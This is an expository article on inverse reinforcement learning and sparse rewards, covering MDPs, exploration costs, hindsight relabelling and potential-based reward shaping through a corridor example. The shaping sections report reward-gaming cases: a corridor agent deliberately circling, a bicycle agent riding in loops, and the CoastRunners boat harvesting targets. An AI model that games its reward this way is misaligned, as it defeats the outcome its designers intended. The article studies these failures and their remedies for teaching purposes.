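# Inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations as a remedy for sparse rewards

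## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, usually according to a rule a designer has written. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is instead used to look for a reward function, starting from a record of an expert's actions, that would make those actions the best available.

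Researchers devised IRL for behaviour whose reward nobody had written down. It also appeals to people who know the reward exactly but have a sparse one, meaning that it is zero (or constant) almost everywhere and informative only when the agent reaches the goal. A robot that gets 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times may wander for a very long time without receiving anything to learn from. If an expert walks the maze once, the record of that walk may hold enough information to build a dense reward, one that separates better steps from worse ones along the way.

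### The Markov decision process

Most of the field uses one formal model, the Markov decision process (MDP). The standard introduction is the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The agent usually does not know $p$ and learns about it by acting.

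Many tasks break into episodes, separate runs that each finish in a terminal state. The horizon is the number of steps that an episode may last, possibly infinite. The agent's objective is the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones discounted:

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. With $\gamma = 1$, all rewards count equally, which works only if their sum is finite.

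A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Without the superscript, $V$ and $Q$ stand for the best values that any policy can achieve, and they satisfy the Bellman equation:

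$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, and a state is worth as much as its best action. Terminal states have value zero. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the equation has exactly one solution when $\gamma < 1$. A policy that picks the action with the highest $Q$ in every state is then optimal, so knowing $Q$ is enough to derive an optimal policy.

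### The corridor

The discussion from here on uses a small example, in which an agent starts in the first cell of a 20-cell corridor. Each cell has two unlabeled buttons. The correct one moves the agent forward a cell, and the wrong one sends it back to the first cell. The correct button varies from cell to cell but stays the same across episodes. Pressing the correct button in cell 20 takes the agent out of the corridor, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other press gives a reward of 0.

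The cell number is the state, the two buttons are the actions, and every transition is deterministic. An agent that knows the corridor needs $21-n$ presses to get out from cell $n$, and only the last press earns a reward of 1, so $V(n) = \gamma^{20-n}$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value is 1 in cell 20, 0.95 in cell 19 and about 0.377 in cell 1. A wrong press uses one step and returns the agent to cell 1, so its value is $\gamma V(1) = \gamma^{20}$, about 0.358, in every cell. In cell 20, the right press is therefore worth 1 and the wrong press 0.358. In cell 1, they are worth 0.377 and 0.358, a gap of less than 0.02, because a mistake there wastes only one step.

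If $\gamma$ is 1 and there is no time limit, every policy that eventually gets out has a return of 1, whether it needs 20 presses or 20 million. Sutton and Barto set nearly this case as an exercise, in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, has it maximise the undiscounted total, and sees no improvement. They ask the reader whether she has effectively communicated what she wants. She has not communicated any preference for speed. A discount would add one, as would a reward of −1 for every step before escape, which they describe as common for mazes. Although the agent receives this second reward at every step, the reward is still sparse in the sense that matters here, because it is −1 whichever button the agent presses.

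### Stating the task and training on it

A reward function defines the task by determining which policies count as good. It also provides the training signal, the numbers from which the learning algorithm computes its updates. A reward can define the task well but be a very poor training signal, or the reverse.

Sutton and Barto argue that the designer should use the reward to specify what she wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In chess, for example, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. If the designer also rewards capturing pieces, the agent may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto add in a footnote that knowledge about how to play is better put elsewhere, such as in the initial policy or the initial value function. This advice bears directly on IRL as a remedy for sparse rewards, because IRL takes knowledge about how to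 act, in the form of demonstrations, and puts it into the reward.

The corridor's reward is faultless by their standard, because one line defines it and no policy can score without leaving the corridor. But it is almost useless as a training signal at the start. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of $Q$ for every state and action. After each press, it moves the estimate for that press towards a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the next cell. If all the estimates start at zero and the reward is zero, the target is also zero, so the estimates don't change until the agent has left the corridor once. An agent pressing at random very rarely does this.

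In other tasks, the reward itself is hard to specify. Rawat and Rust borrow the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what the reward should be. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng, gives the example of driving, where it may be difficult to write down exactly how a driver should weigh one goal against another. Mathewson, of Google DeepMind, complains that most research assumes a meaningful reward is available at every moment, usually because a person has programmed it. He doubts that this approach can work in the real world if someone has to program a reward for every new environment.

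These difficulties are separate. In the driving example, the designer has no statement of the task, while in the corridor she has a perfect one but no usable signal. Demonstrations might help with either problem, but a method that recovers a driver's trade-offs may still fail to get an agent through a corridor.

### Demonstrations and two ways to use them

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the states an expert visits while performing the task, usually with the actions taken, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. It contains no rewards. In the corridor, an expert's demonstration is a list of 20 pairs, each giving a cell and the correct button pressed there. A record of the cells alone would show the expert moving steadily forward, but the agent would still have to discover which buttons to press. Calling the demonstrator an "expert" assumes that the behaviour is optimal or close to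 it.

Behavioural cloning is the most direct use of such a record. It fits a policy to the pairs by supervised learning, with the state as input and the action as the correct answer. It needs no reward and, as Rawat and Rust point out, no assumption that the expert's actions were optimal. It is very hard to improve on in the corridor, because one demonstration fills a table of 20 entries and the agent looks up which button to press. A wrong press does no lasting harm, since it puts the agent back in cell 1, which the table covers. Mistakes in real tasks are rarely so easy to recover from. A car that drifts towards the verge enters states that a good driver's record may not contain, in which case a cloned policy has no examples to follow.

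Given an MDP without its reward and a set of expert demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function $r$ under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. This means that in each state, the expert's action should have a $Q$ value at least about as high as any alternative. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on $r$, including in states the expert never visited.

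Many rewards pass this test. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for leaving passes, as does a reward of 5 for leaving or one of −1 for every press. A reward of zero everywhere also passes, because it makes every policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes this degenerate answer as always available. A reward of −1 for every wrong press and 0 for every correct one passes too, and it gives the agent something to learn from at its first mistake. Even a myopic agent that starts with all its estimates at zero and always presses the button with the higher estimate makes at most 20 mistakes, one per cell, before it gets the whole corridor right.

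All of these candidate rewards fit the demonstration, and which one the algorithm picks determines whether IRL helps an agent stuck on a sparse reward. A reward of 1 for leaving is a correct answer to the IRL problem, but it doesn't make the agent's task any easier. A reward of −1 for every wrong press is also correct, and it removes the difficulty. However, this second reward is equivalent to the cloning table, so in a corridor, inferring a reward has no advantage over cloning.

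### Where the idea came from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing from it. They wanted to acquire skills from people who have them and to find out what a natural system, such as a foraging bee, is optimising. Neither use involves a reward that the designer already knows but the agent cannot find.

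Large applications since then have mostly kept to the original purpose. The largest published one that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences. Its reward function had 360 million parameters, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Nobody could have written down in advance how people weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery.

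Cloning yields a policy directly, but Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient. The corridor example supports this up to a point. If somebody rewires the buttons, the cloned table is useless, but "1 for leaving" still describes the task correctly. If somebody extends the corridor to 200 cells, the table needs 180 more entries and the reward is still one line.

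But the claim is about the true reward, and an inferred one may not transfer well to a changed environment. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well in one environment and lead to different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. For example, after the rewiring, the penalty on wrong presses no longer matches which buttons are wrong. A succinct reward is also not necessarily a good training signal. Apart from a reward of zero everywhere, "1 for leaving" is about as succinct as a reward for the corridor can be, yet the agent cannot learn from it.

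Two other fields worked on similar problems before IRL. Control engineers were studying inverse optimal control by 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked under what conditions a linear control system is optimal for some cost function. The lecture notes *An Invitation to Imitation* use the term inverse optimal control throughout and start from a similar premise, that the demonstrated policy can be thought of as near-optimal for some system with an unknown reward. Economists arrived at the problem through structural estimation, in which they try to infer people's preferences and beliefs from their choices over time instead of just summarising those choices. John Rust's 1987 work is an early landmark, and his survey with Rawat traces how the two literatures converged on nearly the same equations.

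Economists and engineers use the inferred reward for different purposes, though. Rawat and Rust discuss one group of economists who estimated Danish households' preferences over cars under the country's very high tax on new ones, then computed what would happen under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. They needed only the preferences, since the households already knew how to buy cars. An engineer who wants a working robot must still train a policy on the inferred reward, and if that reward is sparse, the robot will again have trouble finding it.

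## Why goal-only rewards make learning hard

A reward given only at the goal makes learning hard in three ways. The agent must first reach the goal without any reward to guide it. Until it does, its learning algorithm has no signal to learn from. Once it receives a reward, it still has to work out which of its earlier actions helped. People often call all three "the sparse-reward problem", but a fix for one can leave the others unsolved. For example, better credit assignment doesn't help an agent that has never reached the goal.

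### No signal before the first success

Q-learning, as the corridor showed, learns nothing before the first escape. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family of algorithms, get stuck in much the same way. These methods adjust the policy's own parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, plays an episode, adds up its return $G$ and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction

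$$G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Each term in the sum is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$, and $G$ scales the step. If $G$ is zero, $\theta$ doesn't change. With a limit of 20 presses per episode, an agent that starts out pressing at random gets a $G$ of zero in all but about one episode in a million.

A constant other than zero doesn't help. Suppose the designer charges −1 per press and stops each episode after 100 presses, so that every failed episode returns −100. REINFORCE then makes every action the agent took less probable, whichever action it was. On average these pushes cancel, because the probabilities in each state always sum to 1:

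$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

What remains in any one batch of episodes is sampling noise. Implementations usually subtract the average return from each $G$ to reduce that noise, and when all the returns are equal, the subtraction leaves exactly zero. (The same thing happens in language-model training when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong.)

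*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) isolated this effect by putting agents in mazes with a constant reward of 0 and measuring how much of the maze each one visited over 10 million steps. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, had a gradient of zero throughout, and the share of the maze it visited stayed roughly constant.

If each press instead earns a reward of −1, the Q-learning estimate for every button the agent tries drops below zero. These estimates don't show which button is correct, but untried buttons stay at zero. An agent that always presses the button with the highest estimate will therefore seek out buttons it hasn't tried, which matters a great deal in the corridor.

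### What random pressing costs

An agent that presses at random gets 20 correct presses out of 20 with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the episode has no time limit, a wrong press only sends the agent back to cell 1 and it carries on from there. Let $E_n$ be the average number of presses it takes to get past cell $n$, starting in cell 1. The agent first has to get past cell $n-1$. Then it presses once in cell $n$, and half the time it lands back in cell 1 with everything to do again:

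$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} E_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_n = 2\,(E_{n-1} + 1).$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this gives 2, 6, 14 and so on, or $E_n = 2^{n+1} - 2$. For 20 cells the average is 2,097,150 presses, and each extra cell roughly doubles it.

Now suppose the agent remembers which button sent it back from each cell and never presses that one there again. In the worst case it guesses wrong in every cell, so it makes 20 mistakes and 20 first correct presses. After a mistake in cell $n$ it also needs $n-1$ presses to walk back, which adds $0 + 1 + \dots + 19 = 190$ presses. The total is at most 230 presses, and about 125 on average, since half the guesses will be right. In a corridor of 200 cells, the worst case is 20,300 presses, while random pressing would need about $3 \times 10^{60}$.

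Both agents face the same sparse reward, so the exponential learning time comes from undirected exploration, not from the reward itself. The agent with a memory learns by checking the cell number after every press to see whether it moved forward.

Theorists make this point with a close relative of the corridor, the combination lock. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin (2023) analyse in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the agent has $H$ steps and two actions. The good action moves it along a chain, the bad one drops it into a dead end for the rest of the episode, and only the good action in the last state gives a reward. The agent explores with an $\varepsilon$-greedy strategy, taking the action that looks best so far except that, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, it picks one at random. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an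 optimal policy, is exponential in $H$, because it needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes before it does meaningfully better than nothing. Learning takes this long because the agent has to get $H$ guesses right in a row, whereas the same strategy is only somewhat slow in bandit problems, where each episode is a single decision.

Foster and Rakhlin then show that optimism reduces the regret to a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and $H$. An optimistic agent adds a bonus to its value estimates wherever it has little data, so that they err on the high side, and then acts as if they were true. Either the action is as good as estimated, or the agent collects data that corrects the estimate. Remembering which buttons failed in the corridor is roughly the simplest form of this approach.

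The exponential scaling also depends on where episodes start. Agarwal and colleagues' table of known results for small state spaces lists both $\varepsilon$-greedy Q-learning and standard policy gradients as exponential in the horizon, assuming every episode starts from one fixed state. They note that policy-gradient methods have much better guarantees if the starting states are spread over the whole environment. An agent that begins in cell 20 of the corridor has an even chance of escaping with its first press, but this requires a way to start episodes there.

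### Passing the credit back

When the random agent first gets out, basic Q-learning learns only that the correct press in cell 20 is worth 1, because the next cell's estimate was still zero when the agent passed through cells 1 to 19. To change the estimate in cell 19, the agent has to return there and press correctly, which takes about another million presses on average because it still presses at random on the way. It then needs about half a million for cell 18, and so on back to cell 1. If estimates jump straight to their targets, the agent needs about 4.2 million presses in total to learn the whole corridor, so credit assignment doubles the already huge number needed to get out once.

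The agent can also do this in fewer updates. If it stores its winning run and updates the cells in reverse order, from 20 down to 1, it fills in all the correct presses in 20 updates without any more presses. This is dynamic programming, which Foster and Rakhlin describe as addressing credit assignment directly, because it turns one long decision into a series of single-step choices, each made with the value of what follows already known. They add that credit assignment is possible because the learner observes the states along the way as well as the final return.

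REINFORCE does not use the states this way. With no discounting and no time limit, it weights every press in the first successful episode by the same return of 1. About half of those two million presses were wrong, and the update makes them more probable along with the right ones. So credit assignment can be a serious problem for some algorithms, but in the corridor it is minor compared with finding the exit.

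### Too many states to cover

An agent with a memory needs only 230 presses, but it fills in a table with one row per cell and visits every cell. Most environments of interest have far too many states for this, so methodical exploration does not solve the whole problem.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrate the difficulty with a toy task. The state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting string into a random target string. It receives −1 at every step until it succeeds. A person would just flip the bits that differ from the target, but an agent that doesn't know to do this has $2^n$ strings to search. At a million strings a second, trying every 50-bit string once would take about 36 years. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that standard algorithms are bound to fail above 40 bits because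 they will never receive any reward other than −1. They also argue that encouraging the agent to visit a greater variety of states would not help, because the space is too large to explore.

The 40-bit limit comes from an argument rather than a measurement. In their experiment, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) solved the task only up to 13 bits, where there are 8,192 strings.

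A task with few underlying states can also produce a huge number of different observations. A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, even if it only stands in one of 20 places. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) built a "diabolical" combination lock with this property in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*. The lock has 100 steps and 10 actions, so random actions open it with probability $10^{-100}$. Each step has two good states with different correct actions, and chance decides which one the agent enters, so memorising a single sequence of actions doesn't work. The agent sees only a noisy, scrambled vector, not the state. Wrong actions also often earn a small reward of 0.1, which makes the problem harder.

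Misra and colleagues gave each algorithm up to 10 million episodes on locks of various lengths. PPO and another standard policy-gradient method, A2C, failed on locks longer than 3 steps. Random actions would open a 5-step lock about 100 times in 10 million episodes, so sparsity alone doesn't explain why these algorithms failed on such short locks. They learned to collect the 0.1 reward instead. HOMER, the method Misra and colleagues propose, solved every length up to 100. It learns to group observations that behave alike, trains a policy to reach each group, and explores from there. Misra and colleagues prove that the number of episodes HOMER needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states, provided each observation determines the state behind it. The lock satisfies this condition by construction, so the experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold but is weaker evidence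 that it would work on robots.

Better neural networks alone may not make exploration easy, even if they make prediction easy. HOMER's guarantee on computing time assumes that the prediction problems it poses are easy to solve, and in practice such problems often are. But in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) construct environments with few hidden states in which exploring takes far more computation than the matching prediction problem. They can choose the environments so that the gap exceeds any fixed power of the problem's size. Their result relies on a cryptographic assumption, roughly that certain patterns are hard to learn from very noisy data. These environments are worst cases, and the paper also discusses several special cases in which exploration does reduce to prediction.

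### Two remedies that need no expert

Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, lets an agent learn from failed episodes by changing the goal afterwards. The policy takes the goal as an extra input. If the agent aims for one string of bits and reaches another, the algorithm stores both the original episode and a copy whose goal is the string the agent reached. It recomputes the rewards for the copy, which then counts as a success. With relabelling, DQN solved bit-flipping tasks of up to 50 bits. On a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck, or pick up a box and place it, the base algorithm solved none of the tasks alone and all of them almost perfectly with relabelling. In the picking task, however, half of the training episodes started from one recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train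 it otherwise at the time, though they later managed by sometimes putting the goal on the table.

The method needs a task in which ordinary states can serve as goals, and it relies on the network to apply what it learns about one goal to others. Bit-flipping is ideal for this, but the corridor isn't, because relabelling a run that reached cell 7 teaches the agent about reaching cell 7 and nothing about the button in cell 15. More recently, Vazaios, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, added relabelling to a search algorithm modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The combined system learned 50-bit flipping, a maze, and a task of finding equations that fit a table of data, where it beat both plain reinforcement learning and plain supervised learning. But the agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled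 examples and became unstable with too many. Relabelling only with an episode's final state, which had worked for DQN on bit-flipping, did not work here. All the test environments were deterministic.

Novelty bonuses encourage exploration by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest kind counts the visits $N$ to each state and adds a reward proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Counting doesn't help if observations never repeat, so random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate the outputs of a second, fixed, randomly initialised network, and uses the imitation error, which is large on unfamiliar observations, as the bonus. With RND, the policy-gradient methods that Misra and colleagues tested went from solving 3-step locks to 25-step ones, but still failed at 50 and 100 steps. On the robot arm, an agent with a count-based bonus made some progress at sliding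 the puck but none at the other two tasks.

An exploration bonus also runs out as the agent collects it. Agarwal and colleagues built an environment with two locks, one ending in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. PPO with RND typically explored one lock to the end, settled into a fixed routine there and never went back to try the other. For locks of 5 to 15 steps, it found the better reward in 40 to 55 per cent of runs, about what picking a lock at random would give. Their own method keeps its earlier policies and starts new exploration from the places those policies reach, and it found the better reward in every run. Foster and Rakhlin list many such techniques from the past decade but write that it "remains unclear" how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and where.

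### A sparse reward that did little harm

Some agents learn well from a goal-only reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal until a symmetry axis lines up with an x-ray beam, which usually takes an experienced person. The agent receives the diffraction pattern and chooses two rotations of up to 10 degrees each. It succeeds when it gets within 5 degrees of the axis. Their preferred reward is dense: it rewards every reduction in the remaining angle and adds 100 for success. For comparison, they trained another agent on a cubic crystal with a reward of −1 per step and the same 100 for success. That agent learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end of training.

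Geometry suggests why. A circle with a radius of 5 degrees covers about 0.2 per cent of a sphere, and a cubic crystal has six equivalent axis directions, so roughly one orientation in 90 counts as a success. An agent that turns the crystal at random will succeed fairly often, and the resulting differences in its returns give it something to learn from. A bad rotation sets it back a step or two, whereas a wrong press in cell 20 of the corridor undoes all progress since cell 1. Oppliger and colleagues made the comparison only on the cubic crystal, which their agents aligned in the fewest steps. A tetragonal crystal has two suitable directions, so only about one orientation in 260 would count as a success, and a narrower tolerance would make success rarer still.

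An untrained agent's success rate is worth measuring before collecting demonstrations. If the agent succeeds once in a few hundred attempts, training it longer on the goal-only reward may be enough.

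## Reward shaping and reward harvesting

When an agent reaches the goal too rarely to learn from it, the designer can also reward progress along the way. This is called reward shaping. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, but the agent trains on

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s'),$$

where $R$ is the task's own reward and $F$ is the shaping reward, an extra amount for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$.

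The idea comes from training animals. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. A trainer can keep adjusting the reward while watching the dog, but Parr doubts this is practical with robots. The designer of a reinforcement learning agent usually fixes $F$ in advance and lets the agent maximise $R'$ over millions of steps, which gives it plenty of time to find any mistake in $F$.

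### A bonus for every step forward

Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a reward of 0.1 for every press that moves the agent forward, including the one that takes it out, and no penalty for a press that sends it back to cell 1. Episodes stop after 200 presses and there is no discounting. This is a much better training signal than the goal-only reward. The agent can tell the two buttons in a cell apart as soon as it has tried the correct one, because only that button is rewarded.

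The shaped reward $R'$ causes a problem once the agent knows the way to the exit. Going straight there earns $20 \times 0.1 + 1 = 3.0$ and ends the episode. If the agent instead walks to cell 20 and presses the wrong button there, it earns 1.9 in 20 presses and returns to cell 1 without a penalty. It can do this ten times in an episode, for a total of 19.0. An agent that maximises $R'$ therefore learns the 19 correct buttons that lead to cell 20, then deliberately presses the wrong one next to the exit. Its return on the original reward is 0, the same as if it had learned nothing.

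An agent that also observes how many presses remain can do slightly better, earning a total of 20.1 by making nine circuits and then leaving on press 200. This completes the task on the last press allowed.

A smaller bonus can stop the circling, but how small it must be depends on the length of the episode. With a bonus of $b$, going straight out earns $20b + 1$ and ten circuits earn $190b$, so going straight out is better if $b$ is below 1/170, or about 0.006. With 2,000 presses, this threshold drops to about 0.0005. With no time limit and $\gamma = 0.95$, it is about 0.057, so the bonus of 0.1 still fails (circling forever is worth 1.94 and leaving is worth 1.66). If the agent observes how many presses remain, no positive bonus is small enough, because the agent can always circle first and leave at the end. Parr says that balancing the rewards could work but is tricky in practice. The designer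 would have to find the loop with the highest return before the agent does, which is easy in a corridor but hard in almost any other environment.

### Agents that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding closer to the goal and did not penalise it for riding off in another direction. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A bicycle riding in a circle approaches a distant goal about half the time, so the agent collected rewards on that half and received no penalty on the other. Parr points out that a reward for balancing could cause the same behaviour, since turning towards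 the goal may risk a fall while the agent can keep earning the reward by circling.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

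Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. That description fits the loop, but in the bicycle experiment Randløv and Alstrøm added their own reward to help the agent reach a goal, whereas the CoastRunners researchers used a score that someone else had designed and that did not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI lists learning from demonstrations among the remedies, reasoning that the vast majority of people would try to finish the race.

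"Harvesting" here describes how these agents repeatedly collect intermediate rewards instead of completing the task. The usual terms in the literature are broader. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and had collected around 60 examples by 2020. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses "reward hacking" for the harm done by optimising an inaccurate reward. Both terms include failures that don't involve looping, such as a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

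### Paying for differences in potential

The corridor, the bicycle and the boat all have a loop that earns more than it costs. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules such loops out. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and sets

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves to a lower one. Over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_N$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

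$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent's policy has no influence on $\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero wherever the episode ends, shaping therefore changes every return from a given start by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

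The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers tasks without an end as well: for any $\Phi$, a policy is optimal under $R'$ exactly when it is optimal under $R$. The proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, takes the Bellman equation for $R$, subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adds and subtracts $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

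The first three terms in the square brackets are $R'$. So if $Q'(s,a)$ stands for $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, the line reads

$$Q'(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a')\Big],$$

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. When $\gamma < 1$ that equation has only one solution, so $Q'$ must be the table of optimal action values under $R'$. It differs from $Q$ only by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in state $s$, so the same actions come out on top.

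Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one: $V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$. This matters because learning algorithms rarely reach the exact optimum. A policy whose value is 0.01 below optimal under the shaped reward is also 0.01 below optimal under the original reward.

A potential that rises by 0.1 per cell, from 0 in cell 1 to 1.9 in cell 20, and is 0 outside can repair the corridor's shaping reward. Without discounting, each forward press within the corridor still earns 0.1, but a wrong press in cell $n$ now loses $0.1(n-1)$, which is exactly what the agent has collected since it was last in cell 1. A full circuit earns 1.9 and loses 1.9, so ten circuits earn nothing. An agent that goes straight out collects 1.9 on the way. Its last press earns the goal reward of 1 and loses the 1.9, so its total is 1.0, as it was before shaping.

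The press that completes the task now has a reward of −0.9, but it is still the better choice because pressing the wrong button in cell 20 has a reward of −1.9.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the formula makes the forward rewards shrink from 0.095 in cell 1 to 0.005 in cell 19, and the discounted total of a circuit is again zero. Parr notes that people sometimes leave the discount out of the formula. In this corridor, the omission might be harmless with steps of 0.1, because leaving is worth 0.91 and circling forever is worth 0.82. But if the designer doubles the potential to 0.2 per cell, circling is worth 1.65 and leaving 1.43, so the agent goes back to harvesting.

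### Where an episode ends

The proof uses the relation $V'(s') = V(s') - \Phi(s')$ in every state the agent can enter. A terminal state has a value of zero under any reward, so the relation fails there unless the state's potential is also zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should prefer the second. Suppose a designer gives the first a potential of 1,000, the second 10, and the state before them 0. The shaped rewards are then $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, and the agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Leaving the shaping reward off the final transition doesn't solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just before the end can differ in the same way.

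Grześ shows that the rule also applies to time limits. Suppose the corridor agent wastes 181 presses in cell 1, then walks forward and is standing in cell 20 when the episode stops at press 200. If cell 20 keeps its potential of 1.9, the agent ends with 1.9, more than the 1.0 it would get for leaving. The designer has to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, which removes the 1.9 on the last press. Cell 20 can keep its usual potential when the agent only passes through it.

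### Whether other forms are safe

Some other changes to a reward are harmless, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. But Ng and colleagues proved that if a designer adds a reward $F$ that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which adding it makes a worse policy optimal.

Suppose that there is no discounting and that two routes from $s$ to $s'$ collect different totals of $F$. In some task, the route with the lower total will be better, but by less than the difference in $F$, so the shaping will reverse the agent's choice. To prevent this in every task, all routes between the same two states must collect the same total, and a loop must collect zero, like standing still. $F$ is then a difference of potentials, where $\Phi(s)$ is the total that the agent collects on any route from some fixed state to $s$.

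However, a designer usually has one task in mind, and other shaping rewards may be safe in that task. A reward of −1 for every wrong press in the corridor is not a difference of potentials, since pressing the wrong button in cell 1 is a loop with an added reward of −1. This reward leaves the best policy unchanged only because the designer already knows which buttons are wrong. If someone rewires the corridor, the same reward can make the agent avoid the exit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that the potential-based form remains the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transitions.

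### The best potential is the answer itself

The theorem holds for any $\Phi$, so it doesn't help the designer choose one. The proof does suggest an ideal choice, $\Phi = V$, the optimal value function. Every state then has an optimal value of zero in the shaped task. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.95$, every correct press, including the one that leaves, has a shaped reward of exactly 0. A wrong press has a shaped reward of about −0.02 in cell 1 and −0.64 in cell 20. This is the same pattern as the reward of −1 for each wrong press and 0 for each correct one, from which even a myopic agent can learn the corridor.

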